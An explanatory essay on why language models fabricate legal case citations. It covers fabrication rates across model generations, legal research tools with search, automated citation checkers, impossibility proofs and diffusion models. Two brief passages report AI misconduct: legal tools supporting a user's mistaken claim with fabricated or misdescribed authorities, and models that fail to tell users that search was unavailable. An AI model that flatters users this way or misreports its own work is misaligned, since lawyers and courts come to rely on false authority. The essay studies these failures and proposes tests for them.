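Newer models also put more citations in each document. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12 percent chance of containing at least one fabrication at the best GPT-4o rate and a 49 percent chance at GPT-5.1's rate. With twenty citations, the chances would be 22 and 74 percent.

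### Which cases the models cite

The overall rate also depends on which cases a model tries to cite. The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations each. For one GPT-4o model the median was only 105. A less famous case may fit an argument better, but a model is less likely to have memorized its citation.

A model can therefore get better at recalling every kind of case and still fabricate more overall. The numbers in this example are invented.

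| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per document | 10 | 20 |
| Share meant for well-known cases | 90% | 50% |
| Fabrication rate, well-known cases | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fabrication rate, little-known cases | 30% | 15% |
| Overall fabrication rate | 3.9% | 7.75% |
| Fabricated citations per document | 0.39 | 1.55 |

The newer model is half as likely to fail on either kind of case. Its overall failure rate still doubles because half of its citations are now to little-known cases, and each document contains four times as many fabrications.

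This probably isn't the whole explanation for GPT-5.1. The GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and also had the lowest fabrication rates, so the move toward lesser-known cases came with a large improvement. But the medians could be misleading because a nonexistent case has no citation count. If GPT-5.1 tried to cite more obscure cases and failed, those attempts would probably not lower its median. Separate fabrication rates for famous and obscure cases would help settle the question, but Liu and colleagues don't report them.

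### Newer models without search

On tests of general knowledge, how much a model remembers and how often it declines to answer change separately. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists scores for OpenAI models on SimpleQA with browsing disabled. The last column below is the remainder.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
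| GPT-5, main version | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5, small thinking version | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The thinking version of GPT-5 got more questions right than GPT-4o but declined to answer about as rarely. The small version of GPT-5 had much less knowledge and declined about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 54 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4o. Its low overall share of wrong answers therefore came from abstaining, which, according to the rewards view, developers can change without improving memory.

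Newer models don't always abstain more often, though. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Recall of general facts has improved. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, notes on an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), says the earlier Mythos Preview answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. This improvement may not carry over to legal citations. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and colleagues found that larger models did little better at closed-book citation than smaller ones.

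OpenAI's progress is harder to measure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for errors, with the largest gains at low reasoning settings. But OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, and the card's section on hallucinations gives no closed-book rate. Astra may well fabricate fewer cases than GPT-5.1, but this test doesn't show how many fewer.

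### Legal research tools with search

Search reduces errors even in models that already make few. On FActScore, a test of long factual answers, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate for the thinking version of GPT-5 of 3.7 percent without browsing and 1.0 percent with it. On two other tests, the rate fell from 1.1 to 0.7 percent and from 1.4 to 0.8 percent.

Commercial legal research tools search large databases of court opinions before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that the method reduced hallucinations in a Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

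Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, tested such claims with more than 200 legal questions, publishing their plan beforehand. They found that Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. All three did better than GPT-4 without legal search. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and the Westlaw tool 42 percent. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent, so it avoided some errors by not answering fully.

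Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point, so these percentages aren't rates of invented cases. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled. In another, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position in the same-sex marriage case. The Westlaw tool came closer to fabrication when it described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

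These percentages are also shares of answers, while Liu and colleagues report shares of citations. An answer can have several citations and still fail because of one sentence. The 17 to 33 percent therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.1's 6.57 percent, and it doesn't show that legal search tools invent more cases than a chatbot without search.

A newer study, *When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), tested whether models can check a description of a case once a search has found the right opinion. Seven models received the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, each with a one-line description of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The models had to say whether the opinion supported the description, contradicted it or did neither. A language model had written the 3,396 descriptions, and about a quarter of them were accurate.

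The best models correctly judged whether an opinion supported a description of it up to 97 percent of the time. Even with the opinion in the prompt, models sometimes accepted a description that it didn't support. They detected contradictions more reliably than missing support, and their accuracy fell most when a description added a relevant-sounding precedent that the decision never mentioned. The test only measures how well models check descriptions, but a model that misses such an addition when checking may also miss one in its own draft.

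### How a system with search can still invent a case

A system with search can fabricate a case in three situations: the model doesn't search, the search finds nothing suitable, or the model adds something from memory to what it found. Let s be the share of citations for which it searches and h the share of those searches that find a suitable case. The overall fabrication rate is

f = (1 − s) × c + s × (1 − h) × m + s × h × a,

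where c, m and a are the fabrication rates without a search, after a failed search and after a successful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system searches for 90 percent of its citations and finds a suitable case 80 percent of the time. If c is 7 percent, m is 5 percent and a is 0.5 percent, the overall rate is about 2 percent. About four-fifths of the fabrications come from missing or failed searches, although those account for only 28 percent of the citations.

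The first situation depends partly on whether the model admits that it hasn't searched. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require search, disabled the search tool, and measured how often the final answer didn't mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released in the same year, which suggests that training can change the behavior.

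A search can fail because no court has made the decision the lawyer wants or because the database is incomplete. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from briefs filed before 2022, CourtListener had no match for 2,854, or about 10 percent. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a case doesn't exist, and a model that finds nothing has to answer from memory or abstain.

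Searching for law is also harder than searching for a fact. Magesh and colleagues point out that an opinion can closely match the question but come from the wrong state or period. Even when the search finds the right rule for a special situation, the model may follow a more general rule that appeared far more often in its training text.

The user's request can make fabrication worse. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of studies, describes tools that support a user's mistaken legal claim with fabricated or misdescribed authorities instead of correcting it. This may happen even when the search works perfectly and returns cases that contradict the user. The review also concludes that the main advantage of legal tools comes from their curated databases, which show how later courts have treated a case, rather than from retrieval alone.

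A search result that shows only a case's name and citation can keep the model from fabricating a citation, but the model needs the opinion's text to avoid a false quotation. This may partly explain the shift from fake cases to false quotations that Elrod described.

### Automated citation checking

Software can also check citations after a model has written them. Liu and colleagues built a checker that lists every citation, quotation and holding in an excerpt and marks each one as pending, correct or hallucinated. At each step, the checker's model picks the action it predicts will be most informative, such as looking up a citation, opening an opinion, searching within it or searching the web, and then updates the list. The checker can take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and it averaged about 17 with GPT-5.

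The researchers tested it on 390 excerpts, mostly from real appeals briefs in which they had planted errors. They measured recall, the share of errors the checker found, and precision, the share of its flags that were right. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the May 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8 percent and an F1 of 60.5 percent. In a later version, Liu and colleagues revised these figures and added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model.

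| | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, later version | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations found | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| False quotations found | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holdings found | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincites found | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, all errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
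| F1 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 found nearly all the fabricated citations, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Both were worst at finding wrong pincites, largely because free databases often lack official page numbers.

The perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks, because the planted citations name reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The citations with mismatched case names are a better test, and a check for such mismatches would also catch ChatGPT's *Varghese* citation.

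Gaps in the CourtListener database cause many of the false alarms. The May test included 129 correct citations that CourtListener didn't have. GPT-5 flagged 24 percent of them as hallucinated, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged 66 percent. If about 10 in every 100 real citations are missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 would wrongly flag two or three of those 10, and Qwen3.5 about seven. GPT-5.1 would fabricate roughly seven in 100 citations, so a lawyer who checked them with Qwen3.5 could face about as many false alarms from these gaps alone as actual fabrications.

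GPT-5 did better because it often kept searching after a lookup failed. When CourtListener had no record of "1996 WL 451054", the model searched the web and found a court document with the same number and plaintiff. It also wasted many steps, looking up the same citation more than once in about a third of the excerpts. The excerpts contained at most 17 citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

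Some apparent false alarms turned out to be citation errors made by humans. One brief, written before ChatGPT existed, cited *Vela v. City of Houston* to volume 216 of F.3d instead of volume 276.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers build citation checking into their free products. If a system fabricated 6.57 percent of its citations and a checker caught 97 percent of those, about 2 in 1,000 citations would still be fabricated. That estimate assumes that real fabrications are as easy to catch as the planted mismatches, and that the model doesn't replace a rejected citation with another invented one.

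## Which causes are inherent in next-token prediction

Elrod traces fabrication to how language models are trained and structured, while Charlotin thinks it is to some extent fixable. Both may be right, because a cause can be inherent in three ways. It can follow from the training objective, so any model that fits its text well will fabricate. It can follow from writing one token at a time, so a model that wrote in another order would avoid it. Or it can affect any system built on a language model, whatever rewards, search tools or checks developers add.

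Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the training objective and write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their lower bound on errors applies to any method of fitting a model to text. In the abstract of their *Nature* article, they blame "next-word pretraining" for the initial pressure to hallucinate. This is one such method, and another that fit text equally well would create the same pressure.

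### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim much more broadly that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design, training or prompts. They treat a model as a computable function, one that a program can work out in finite time for any input. Another computable function, f, gives the one correct answer to each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

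The proof numbers all the models and all the possible inputs. It then chooses f so that the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each input differs from the answers of the model with the same number and all earlier models. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

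The proof relies on correct answers constructed to make the models fail. It shows that such a set of answers exists, but not that American case law is one. The list of published cases is finite, and a program can store it. At 100 characters each, the names and citations of about 140,000 F.3d opinions would take up only 14 megabytes.

Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would make infinitely many errors, but lawyers would never see them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that there is a single set of correct answers on which every model makes infinitely many errors, but argues that such errors need not matter statistically.

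Xu and colleagues also limit their claim in two ways that matter for legal research. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model can decline any number of questions before it answers one. They say their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with an outside source of knowledge, such as a database, which would exclude a legal tool that consults an index of cases.

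Some versions of the argument count abstention as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) does this in its example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate. Under that rule, a model that stays silent or refuses still fails, but by leaving a question unanswered rather than by stating a falsehood.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Xu and colleagues and calls hallucination "an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models". The paper tries to prove that every model makes infinitely many errors, but its proof guarantees only one error per model because it assigns input k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k. The earlier proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

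Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. This argument is closer to the thin-memory explanation, but it doesn't strictly apply to case law, which is large but finite. An 8-billion-parameter model that uses two bytes per weight takes up 16 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the F.3d list. The model also has to store much else, so it may still lose many citations, although no theorem implies that it must.

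In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) examines how much of the computability argument still holds when a system can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Such a system can easily avoid false answers, but it is hard for it to answer enough questions. For standard systems of arithmetic, Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can correctly answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. This obstacle disappears in areas where a program can settle every question, such as whether a citation appears in a finite index.

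### Valid answers and the full range of answers

Another group of theorems concerns how much a model can generate without generating anything false. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks one "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals the valid strings one by one. After each, the learner must produce a new string without being told whether it is valid. The paper proves that a learner can always reach a point after which every string it produces is valid.

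Their method achieves this by producing strings from a narrower and narrower part of the language. To see why, suppose the valid set is either all the whole numbers or all those from some unknown starting point upward, and the opponent has revealed every number from −5 to 100. The learner can safely continue with 101, 102 and so on. But to cover the whole set, it has to decide whether −6 is valid, and if the opponent reveals −6, the learner has the same problem with −7.

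In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that, for most of the interesting lists of candidate languages, a learner that sees only valid examples can't learn to produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones. The theorem covers all models that write one token at a time, but it doesn't depend on their writing that way. It requires only that a program can determine whether the model could ever produce a given string.

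Case law differs from this setting because the number of real cases is finite and a lawyer usually needs a few good authorities rather than every case. A model that cited only cases it had memorized well would avoid most fabrications but miss many obscure decisions, including some that bind the court in question.

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears if the learner sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples. For case law, developers could generate unlimited examples by checking a model's citations against an index, provided the index was complete enough that they didn't label real cases as invalid.

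### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the fault lies in what these models always do, even when their output is correct. They call the output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

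The pretraining penalty supports part of this argument, since it measures only how well the model predicts the text. But minimizing that penalty can still produce a model whose output depends on what is true, because predicting a frequently cited case well means reproducing its real citation. The probes that detected invented details show that some models also carry information about which details are false. Post-training can reward correct answers directly.

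Whether a system aims to be accurate doesn't determine how often it fabricates cases. A pocket calculator has no such aim, and it is very reliable. So even if, as a defender could reply, the model still doesn't aim to be accurate and merely produces what earned rewards, that doesn't establish that fabrication is inherent.

### The fixed table

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a model that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This model never hallucinates, and it counts as a language model in their framework because any set of probabilities over texts does.

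The example disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but it is weak evidence about general assistants, because the table can't compare two opinions, apply a rule to a client's facts, or answer a question that nobody entered in advance. Das and Srivastava's theorem suggests that guaranteeing no hallucination requires such limits, because in their framework only a model that never goes beyond its training data is sure to avoid it.

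A legal assistant could use a table of real cases for its citations and still let the model write the argument freely. Whenever the model began a citation, the software could set to zero the probability of every token that didn't continue an entry in the table.

In the earlier *Zicherman* example, the model assigned probabilities of 0.62 to volume 516, 0.14 to volume 43 and 0.06 to volume 92. All three lead to real decisions in the dispute. If the index contained only those three, the probabilities would rescale to about 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07, and the index would determine the rest of each citation. The chance of getting the Supreme Court citation would rise from 25 to 76 percent, and the remaining attempts would also produce real citations. The model's weights would be the same, and it would still write one token at a time.

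This method would block some real cases if it used an index with gaps, such as CourtListener. The software would also have to let the model abandon a citation. Otherwise, the model would cite a real but irrelevant case whenever no suitable one existed. Even with a real and relevant case, the model could still generate an incorrect description of the holding or a fake quotation.

### Models that write in another order

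Diffusion language models provide some evidence on whether generating text from left to right causes fabricated citations. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. In principle, it could fill in a year or a holding before the case name.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two small diffusion models with similar left-to-right ones. It paired LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, which has a similar design and size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights Dream's training started from. The base models answered 5,000 factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and 2,000 questions about species and medicines that don't exist.

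| Base model | Order of writing | Wrong when it answered | Treated invented names as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

Both diffusion models did worse than their counterparts on both tests. This counts against the idea that changing the order of writing would be enough to stop fabrication. It doesn't rule out left-to-right writing as a cause, because these diffusion models couldn't change a token once they had filled it in, so an early mistake still constrained the tokens they filled in later.

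Guo and Tan found that the constraint could also work backward. A model would sometimes fill in a stray number or programming term late in the text, then write the earlier text to fit it instead of answering the question. This happened in 58 percent of the broken Dream outputs they classified and 38 percent of the LLaDA ones. A quotation mark or page number could presumably constrain a diffusion model's earlier text in the same way.

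The comparison is also uneven. According to *MDPO* (2025), Dream's diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen's original training. Researchers also disagree about which model departs more from left-to-right order. Guo and Tan say that LLaDA mostly fills in text from left to right and Dream doesn't, whereas *MDPO* finds that Dream tends to fill the earliest blanks and LLaDA tends to fill those at both ends.

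After post-training, all four diffusion models that Guo and Tan tested accepted fewer invented names than their left-to-right counterparts. The largest gap was 39 versus 80 percent. But three of the four were still wrong more often when they answered ordinary questions. Guo and Tan attribute much of the variation to post-training. Dream, for instance, often refused to discuss any medicine, real or not.

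*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two orders of writing within a single model, Dimple. When Dimple described photographs by diffusion, 19.6 percent of the objects it mentioned weren't in the pictures. The figure fell to 16.2 percent when it wrote in an order closer to left to right. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 11.7 percent. Neither study involved case citations, but together they suggest that the order of writing matters less than how well developers have trained the model.

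### Testing the six causes

The table shows whether each cause would still lead to fabricated citations in finished answers after one change to the system. In the last column, the change is a check that would remove any citation whose name and address don't match an entry in an index assumed to be complete.

| Cause | Error-free training text | Another order of writing | Rewards for abstaining | Check against an index |
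|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular formats | Yes | Yes | Less often | No |
| Thin memory | Yes | Probably | Less often | No |
| Statistical fitting | Yes | Yes | Less often | No |
| Rewards for answering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unused internal signal | Yes | Probably | Less often | No |
| Left-to-right writing | Yes | In another form | Less often | No |

**Error-free text.** Removing errors from the training text would leave the citation format just as regular, and most cases would still appear only a few times. The statistical proof already assumes error-free text. Graders could still give no credit for abstaining, and a model could still fail to act on its internal signal. In the left-to-right account, the errors that matter are ones the model has just written. Clean text would mainly stop models from memorizing reprinted fabrications such as *Varghese*.

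Most of these causes would probably remain in a model that doesn't write from left to right, such as a diffusion model. It could also use the citation format to invent a plausible citation, for example by filling in 2008 and then choosing a volume from that year. The statistical bound doesn't depend on the order of writing, and neither does grading, because a grader sees only the finished answer. Thin memory would probably remain too, although training on both sides of a blank might help a model connect a case's name with its volume and page. It's unclear whether diffusion models also have an unused internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. The diffusion base models accepted most invented names, but Guo and Tan didn't examine whether they had such a signal. Left-to-right commitment would disappear by definition, but the stray late tokens in Dream's answers show that a similar problem can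 replace it. A model that could revise its tokens might avoid both problems.

Rewarding abstention removes the fourth cause directly. It can stop the model from turning a weak memory into an answer, though it doesn't add memories or make the format less regular. It also moves the model away from the calibration that produces errors in the statistical argument. It should strengthen the link between the internal signal and abstention, and could teach a model to abandon an answer before it names a case. None of these effects would be complete. The models that Wei and colleagues trained this way still gave some wrong answers, and a false citation that resembles a real memory may produce no warning.

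A system can check every citation in a model's draft against an index of real cases and remove any it can't find. All six causes could still affect the draft, but the check would remove fabricated citations, so fabrication isn't inherent in every system built on a language model. The check wouldn't catch false quotations.

Only statistical fitting follows directly from the training objective, though the number of errors it causes depends on how well the model can tell real citations from false ones. Any system that learns citations from text will also face their regular formats, which come from the law, and will remember some cases poorly because people rarely write about them. Developers choose to reward answering. Their choices probably also explain, at least in part, why models fail to act on an internal signal, since training can change how often a model abstains.

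### Experiments that would settle the remaining disputes

The effect of writing order is still uncertain because no comparison has held everything else equal. Researchers could train two models of the same size from scratch on the same court opinions, one to write left to right and the other to fill in blanks and revise what it filled in. They would then give both models identical post-training and the same requests for supporting cases. If the model that could revise fabricated far fewer cases while declining to answer equally often, then being unable to revise earlier words would be an important cause of fabrication.

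It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from cases the model has never seen and how much from cases it has seen but not retained. Researchers could settle this with a model trained on a fully searchable collection. They would count how often each case appears, then ask the base model for the citations of cases that appear zero, one, ten or a hundred times. Many errors on cases seen ten times would point to limited memory, while errors concentrated on unseen cases would support the argument based on missing facts.

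To find out why the internal signal has so little influence, researchers could save copies of a model throughout post-training. They would probe each copy for the signal just before it names a case and measure how often it abstains. They would run the training both with and without credit for abstaining. The rewards would be responsible if the signal stayed equally clear but led to abstention less and less often only in the runs without credit.

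Settling the dispute over whether an assistant can avoid hallucination and still be useful requires a different kind of test. Lawyers could give the same research problems, including some with no supporting case, to an ordinary assistant, one trained to abstain, and one that can cite only from an index. Graders would count fabricated citations, misused real cases, and relevant authorities missed. If the index-only assistant found nearly as many relevant authorities as the ordinary one without misusing more real cases, avoiding fabricated citations would reduce usefulness only slightly.
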